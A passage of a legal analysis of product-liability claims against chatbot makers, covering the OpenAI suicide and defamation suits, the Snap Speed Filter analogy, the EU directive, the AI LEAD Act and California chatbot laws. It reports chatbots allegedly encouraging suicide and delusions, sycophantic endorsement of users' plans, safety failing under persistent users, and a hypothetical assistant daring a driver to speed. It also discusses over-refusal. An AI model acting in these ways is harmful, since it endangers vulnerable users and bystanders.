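The defective design claim follows the Speed Filter cases, but the reporting claim differs because it blames OpenAI for failing to control someone else, which the law does not usually require. The families would need to show that OpenAI helped create the danger, as KHJ did, for example by showing that ChatGPT encouraged the plan, or persuade a court that the flag itself created a duty. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes another suit, over a shooting at Florida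 State University.

### Terms of use and Snap's pop-up

OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms is weaker than its argument about causation. A company forbids people to use its product for self-harm because it expects some will. The Georgia Supreme Court similarly treated Snap's warning, "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive", as evidence that Snap could foresee the danger, and held that misuse does not automatically end a manufacturer's duty. The Raines sued in California, where manufacturers are also expected to allow for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI could foresee a teenager confiding in a chatbot with human-like mannerisms about as easily as Snap could foresee one driving fast to get a better snap.

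The terms have other limits as a defense. Minors can generally cancel their contracts, so an agreement with a 16-year-old does not give OpenAI much protection. Suzanne Adams never agreed to the terms. Someone who is thinking about suicide is unlikely to change his mind because of a clause he accepted months earlier. Snap's pop-up was at least short and about the act in question.

Warnings have already helped OpenAI in one case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had produced false and damaging statements about him. OpenAI argued early on that it had warned users in its terms that the chatbot was "not fully reliable" (Ballard Spahr, 2024), but the case was not dismissed. OpenAI later won. The judge held that it had taken reasonable care, partly because of its "robust and recurrent warnings", according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case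 against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. She added that holding OpenAI liable merely because its system can make errors would be strict liability, not negligence.

The result in *Walters* seems right, but it should not carry over to *Raine*. Users may not know that ChatGPT invents facts, and once warned, they can easily check what it says. The person who received the false statements in *Walters* also already knew they were untrue. But McGee learned nothing new from Snap's warning, just as a suicidal person learns nothing new from a rule against self-harm, and neither the warning nor the rule removes the reason for the dangerous act.

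The 100 or more referrals are much more comparable to the pop-up than the terms are, and they help OpenAI more. According to Snap, its warning appeared when a user first opened the filter. ChatGPT's referrals appeared during the conversations in which Adam needed them and gave him something to do instead. A jury could reasonably regard that as a serious attempt at care.

But judging by that number, OpenAI's software also identified the danger more than 100 times, and the conversations went on. Repeating a message that isn't working is a weak response when the company could end the session, alert a parent or bring in a human. Each option has drawbacks. A teenager may stop confiding in anyone if he expects the software to tell his parents, and false alarms would embarrass many families. OpenAI would have to explain why these drawbacks still outweighed the benefits after the fiftieth referral.

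### Problems of proof with a chatbot

The Speed Filter worked the same way for everyone, so a lawyer could open it in court and show jurors what McGee had seen. ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question, and they also depend on the user's history and the version of the model. If an expert repeats Adam's prompts and gets only careful replies, that doesn't show what Adam received. If one attempt in 50 produces a dangerous reply, the two sides will disagree about whether the product is defective or just imperfect, and OpenAI will quote *Walters*.

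A low failure rate can also be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 encourages something dangerous. Over a conversation with 1,000 replies, the chance of at least one such reply is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that replies are independent, which is unrealistic because each one depends on what the chatbot has already written. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, chatbots gave in to a persistent user far more often over 25 turns than over five. A company that tests only short exchanges could therefore honestly report a good safety record and still miss the failures that matter in these lawsuits.

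A victim's existing illness is probably the most serious problem for plaintiffs. OpenAI says Adam had been at risk for years. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man who had bipolar disorder before ChatGPT allegedly drove him deeper into his delusions. A defendant generally has to pay for the harm it does to a fragile victim even if a stronger person would have escaped it, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the chatbot made a difference.

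A death following heavy use of ChatGPT is not enough to show that ChatGPT caused it, because so many people use it. According to the lawyers' petition, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. At the national rate of roughly 14 suicides a year per 100,000 people, about 9,500 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have discussed their distress with it, because people discuss nearly everything with it. If ChatGPT raised the total by 1%, it would have caused about 95 deaths, which would be hard to detect in national statistics. It could also have prevented some deaths, and those would be just as hard to detect. Researchers have no comparison like the one between PokéStops and other locations in Pokémon Go.

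Long conversations create another problem because each side can find passages that support its case. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the Raines quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them private. But OpenAI's count of referrals is also selective, because it leaves out what ChatGPT wrote between them.

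Counts can also mislead in the other direction. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after using ChatGPT, and his case is among those Tech Justice Law (2026) brought in October. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He believes ChatGPT convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The count doesn't establish this, since it doesn't show who raised the idea or whether ChatGPT challenged it. Jurors would need to read long stretches of the conversations in sequence and see how the replies changed as Mathias's messages did.

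Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. Their main accusation, as Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe when it was not. A state can try to prove that a statement was false or misleading without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death, though winning would not establish that it had. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026).

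### The transcript and the company's ability to detect danger

Plaintiffs in chatbot cases can also get evidence that the Maynards lacked. The Maynards spent years looking for McGee's phone and never got it, so they had to rely on what her passengers remembered. A chatbot company usually has the whole exchange on its servers. When a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026 because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, the judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs within days. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge also required OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing.

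The hardest question in the Wisconsin crash was whether the feature affected the driver's decision. Landen Brown's snap recorded a speed, but not what anyone in the car was thinking. A chatbot transcript can answer this kind of question, because people often tell a chatbot what they plan to do and why, and sometimes how its last reply affected them. If Adam wrote that a message had changed his mind in either direction, that would be better evidence of causation than anything in the Speed Filter cases. It would still be incomplete, because he may have told his friends something different or left out the most important things.

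Chat records can also help the company. The man accused of starting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for pictures of a burning city, jurors heard at his trial in June 2026. He swore at it when it told him the scene was too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). If victims of the fire sued OpenAI for encouraging him, those messages would be its best defense.

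Plaintiffs' other advantage is that OpenAI can detect more specific signs of danger than Snap could. Snap's app could detect that a phone was moving at 107 mph, but not whether its owner was driving. OpenAI's systems can flag what a person has written about a plan, and allegedly did so before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Such a warning is closer to the specific knowledge alleged in *Internet Brands* than to the general risk that Grindr knew about.

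Reporting every flagged user to the police may be impractical. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users is planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would catch 630 people and wrongly flag about 700,000. Fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct, and the police could not investigate them all. OpenAI therefore needs people to review the flags, and the important evidence is what those reviewers saw. The company would have a good defense if nobody there had seen more than an automatic flag, but doing nothing would be much harder to justify if its staff had read the messages and recognized a plan.

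## Laws on liability for software and chatbots in Europe and the United States

The judge in Megan Garcia's case had to rely partly on a comparison with a ride-hailing app to decide whether a chatbot app could be a product. A legislature can settle that question by defining "product", as the European Union has done for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A US Senate bill would do the same. California has passed narrower laws on companion chatbots and on the defense that an AI acted on its own.

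### What the EU directive covers

A directive is an EU law that tells member states what their own laws must achieve. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its basic rule of strict liability for defective products. The new rules originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026" and the old rules to products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing "9 December" to "8 December".

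Under the directive, software now counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. But the directive's introductory recitals, which guide judges in interpreting it, exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot company could therefore argue that bad advice is only information. It could cite a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

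That argument is weaker for a chatbot, because under the recitals software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot produces its replies by running. Also under the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. A claimant would do best to blame a tendency that training created, such as sycophancy, and use the harmful reply as evidence of it.

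The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. Compulsive use of an app would qualify only if it led to a recognized illness. Anyone who suffers the harm can claim compensation, including a bystander like Wentworth Maynard.

Chatbots already on the market stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified, in which case the law treats them as new products. To count as substantial, a change generally has to alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker had not foreseen in its first risk assessment, and it must create or increase a danger. An update that made a chatbot much more likely to encourage stunts might qualify, though its maker would probably argue that a friendlier tone does not change the product's purpose.

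### How courts will judge a defect

Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its intended users, its reasonably foreseeable use and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. Georgia's risk-utility test compares a design with safer alternatives. A European claimant does not formally need to identify a safer alternative, though doing so would still help.

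Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration and the predictable behavior of children. However, another recital limits it to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and speeding is predictable but not lawful. Justice Bethel wanted a similar limit when he dissented in the Maynards' case. If European judges applied this limit generally, victims of a feature like the Speed Filter would have less protection than in Georgia. The judges don't have to apply it that broadly, because the phrase appears in an explanation of obvious malfunctions such as exploding bottles.

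Warnings are a weaker defense in Europe than in the United States. They cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot use its terms of service to limit its liability to an injured person. Snap's pop-up warning would have given the company little protection under these rules.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defense if the defect came from software it still controls, including updates. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This argument would be difficult to make about sycophancy, since Anthropic had a test for it in 2022.

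### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. But once the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. American plaintiffs can already get such evidence through discovery, so the rule changes more in Europe. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Belgian government has acknowledged that the requirement goes beyond Belgium's existing rules on producing documents.

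Courts must also presume:

- a defect, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned
- causation, if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect
- either or both, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the disputed point is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The third may only bring European plaintiffs to roughly where Americans start, though the directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely". According to the recitals, national courts often require a high degree of probability, whereas an American plaintiff usually has to show only that something is more likely than not.

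The third presumption would also help some victims more than others. It suits someone who cannot explain how training produced a chatbot's reply, or who developed depression after years of using an app. But if the dispute is about why a driver sped, the difficulty is in proving an ordinary human motive, which a judge may not consider technically complex.

### Which countries have adopted it

Reed Smith found that by late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had put the directive into national law and twelve other states had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Austria, a ministry draft had still not become a government bill on 4 December. At least four of the 27 states had therefore passed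 laws, and others may have done so during the fall.

People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a victim in a country that is late in implementing it has to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. The victim might also seek compensation from the state for the delay.

The rules will also vary somewhat among countries that do implement the directive. It allows states to drop the defense based on scientific knowledge, and Finland will continue to exclude it. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easier conditions for the presumption in complex cases, although the directive does not clearly permit this.

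### The AI LEAD Act and the GUARD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. A business that deploys someone else's system would face the same liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also void contract terms that waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability.

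According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the bill would require claimants to prove their case on the balance of probabilities and show proximate cause. Breaking a safety law would count as a defect, and in some incidents a court could infer one. The bill treats risks as likely not obvious to users under 18. Snap's argument that everybody knows 100 mph is dangerous would therefore have been weaker when applied to Jason Davis, the 17-year-old driver in Wisconsin, than to McGee, who was an adult.

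The bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue within four years. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this raises concerns about fairness. The concern is reasonable for strict liability, which could make a developer pay for conduct that was not negligent at the time. It is much weaker for negligence claims, because state law already required developers to take reasonable care.

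Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, signed on to the bill as cosponsors in March 2026, but PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so someone else would have to lead a new attempt.

Hawley also introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, with Senator Richard Blumenthal. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to check users' ages, and fine companies up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. It would do less than the AI LEAD Act to compensate injured people, because it relies on government enforcement. It also wouldn't clearly cover a chatbot that encouraged reckless driving, since speeding is not violence in the ordinary sense.

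### California and other states

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. In a lawsuit over ChatGPT's sycophancy, OpenAI could truthfully say that nobody there decided to endorse the user's plan, but that would not be a defense by itself. The plaintiff would still have to prove their case, and OpenAI could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that ChatGPT did not cause it or that someone else was at fault.

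SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

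An early version of the law would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as the Wisconsin parents said Snapchat's trophies did, but legislators removed that provision. The final law contains no general rule against encouraging physical risks, and it exempts simple voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A family injured by a dare from such a speaker would still have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

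Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that also let individuals sue. These rights are useful mainly when the harm results from breaching a duty listed in the law. For example, someone whose chatbot failed to follow a suicide protocol has a much simpler case than someone whose chatbot praised a dangerous swim.

### Federal override and Section 230

Congress could override some of these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also asked for a legislative proposal to override them, with an exception for child safety, but it cannot repeal state statutes by itself.

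In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put their names to a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose first title covers the governance of frontier AI. A broad federal bill like this is a natural place for a provision overriding state laws, and the effect of such a provision on injured people would depend on its wording. A ban on state laws specifically about AI could cancel SB 243 but leave negligence law intact, because negligence law applies to everyone. AB 316 would be a harder case because it is an AI-specific rule about ordinary lawsuits.

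The AI LEAD Act takes nearly the opposite approach and would "supersede State law only where State law conflicts" with it, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

In 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 immunity for claims about generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it that December. Such a law would spare plaintiffs years of argument over who provides a chatbot's words. Courts would still have to decide whether those words are protected speech, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment.

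### A voice assistant that dares a driver

Suppose a car's built-in assistant tells a driver that his best time over a 12-mile route is 16 minutes and dares him to beat 14. The speed limit is 45 mph for the whole route, so 16 minutes is the fastest legal time, and finishing in 14 would require an average of about 51 mph. The driver speeds up and hits a cyclist.

| Issue | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
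|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant a product? | Yes, though its maker may call the dare information | Yes |
| Must the cyclist prove carelessness? | No | Not for a strict-liability claim |
| What if the company withholds test records? | The court presumes a defect, which the company can rebut | Ordinary court penalties apply |
| Does the driver's speeding matter? | It does not reduce the company's liability if a defect also caused the crash | The company can argue that it breaks the causal chain |
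| What if the assistant came out in 2025? | The old rules apply unless an update substantially modified it | The bill applies if the cyclist sues after it becomes law |

In Europe the cyclist could probably sue both the carmaker and the company that supplied the assistant, because the European Union treats some voice services as components of the products they control. The public can fairly expect an assistant not to set a target that no one can reach legally, and its maker could have prevented such targets by checking each one against the speed limit.

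The laws differ most in how they treat the driver's share of the blame. If the cyclist's losses came to €10 million and the driver was 70% at fault, a company liable under the directive would owe the cyclist the full €10 million. It could then try to recover the driver's share from him under national law. If the AI LEAD Act left apportionment to the states, a company in a state with rules like Georgia's would owe only 30%, or €3 million. If the driver had no money, the cyclist would bear the other €7 million.

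The European approach is better for bystanders, but it can make a company pay for most of a crash that was mainly someone else's fault. This is easier to justify here than for most defects because the assistant urged the driver to speed, and speeding caused the crash. The company could still defend itself by showing that he would have driven just as fast without the dare.

If the driver had injured only himself, the results in Europe and the United States would be more similar. The directive lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the victim is at fault, and an American jury would probably blame him too. But if he were 17, the AI LEAD Act would make it harder for the company to argue that the danger was obvious.

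### Objections and replies

One objection to the directive is its cost to small developers. Januschewsky, who is about to test an app with outside users for the first time, argues that the directive matters more to small software businesses than the EU's AI Act. Strict liability is hard on them because even a careful developer must pay if the product is defective. Even if a small app injures very few people, one serious injury could bankrupt its developer.

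The directive offers developers limited relief. It exempts open-source software developed outside commercial activity. It also lets a small firm that supplies a software component get the larger manufacturer's agreement not to recover the cost of a claim from the firm. Neither rule helps someone selling a finished app, and the injured person can still sue the small firm directly. Exempting small firms would only move the loss to the victim, so affordable insurance is a better answer. The European Commission must report by December 2030 on whether such insurance is available, which is late for a developer launching an app now.

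Others fear that liability will make products too cautious. European lawmakers argued about this again in October 2026, when they split over reviving AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member's reply to the objection about innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament.

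The comparison works for a dare to speed, which has almost no value, but less well for medical advice. A company pays when its chatbot's frank answer injures someone but earns nothing when a similar answer prevents an overdose, so it has a reason to refuse too often. Courts could reduce this problem by counting needless refusals as a harm when they decide how much safety the public can expect. They could also require claimants to identify a harmful tendency in the chatbot, since any chatbot will sometimes give a bad answer.

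Companies also object to conflicting state rules. Leake & Andersson report that 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025. A company may need different disclosures and age checks in each state, which is a burden for small firms. But car and drug manufacturers have long dealt with liability law that differs from state to state, and a safer design usually helps in every state. The AI LEAD Act would set a common minimum but still let state laws differ. A federal law overriding state law would remove more of the differences, but if Congress removed people's right to sue under state law without creating a federal one, some injured people would have no claim.
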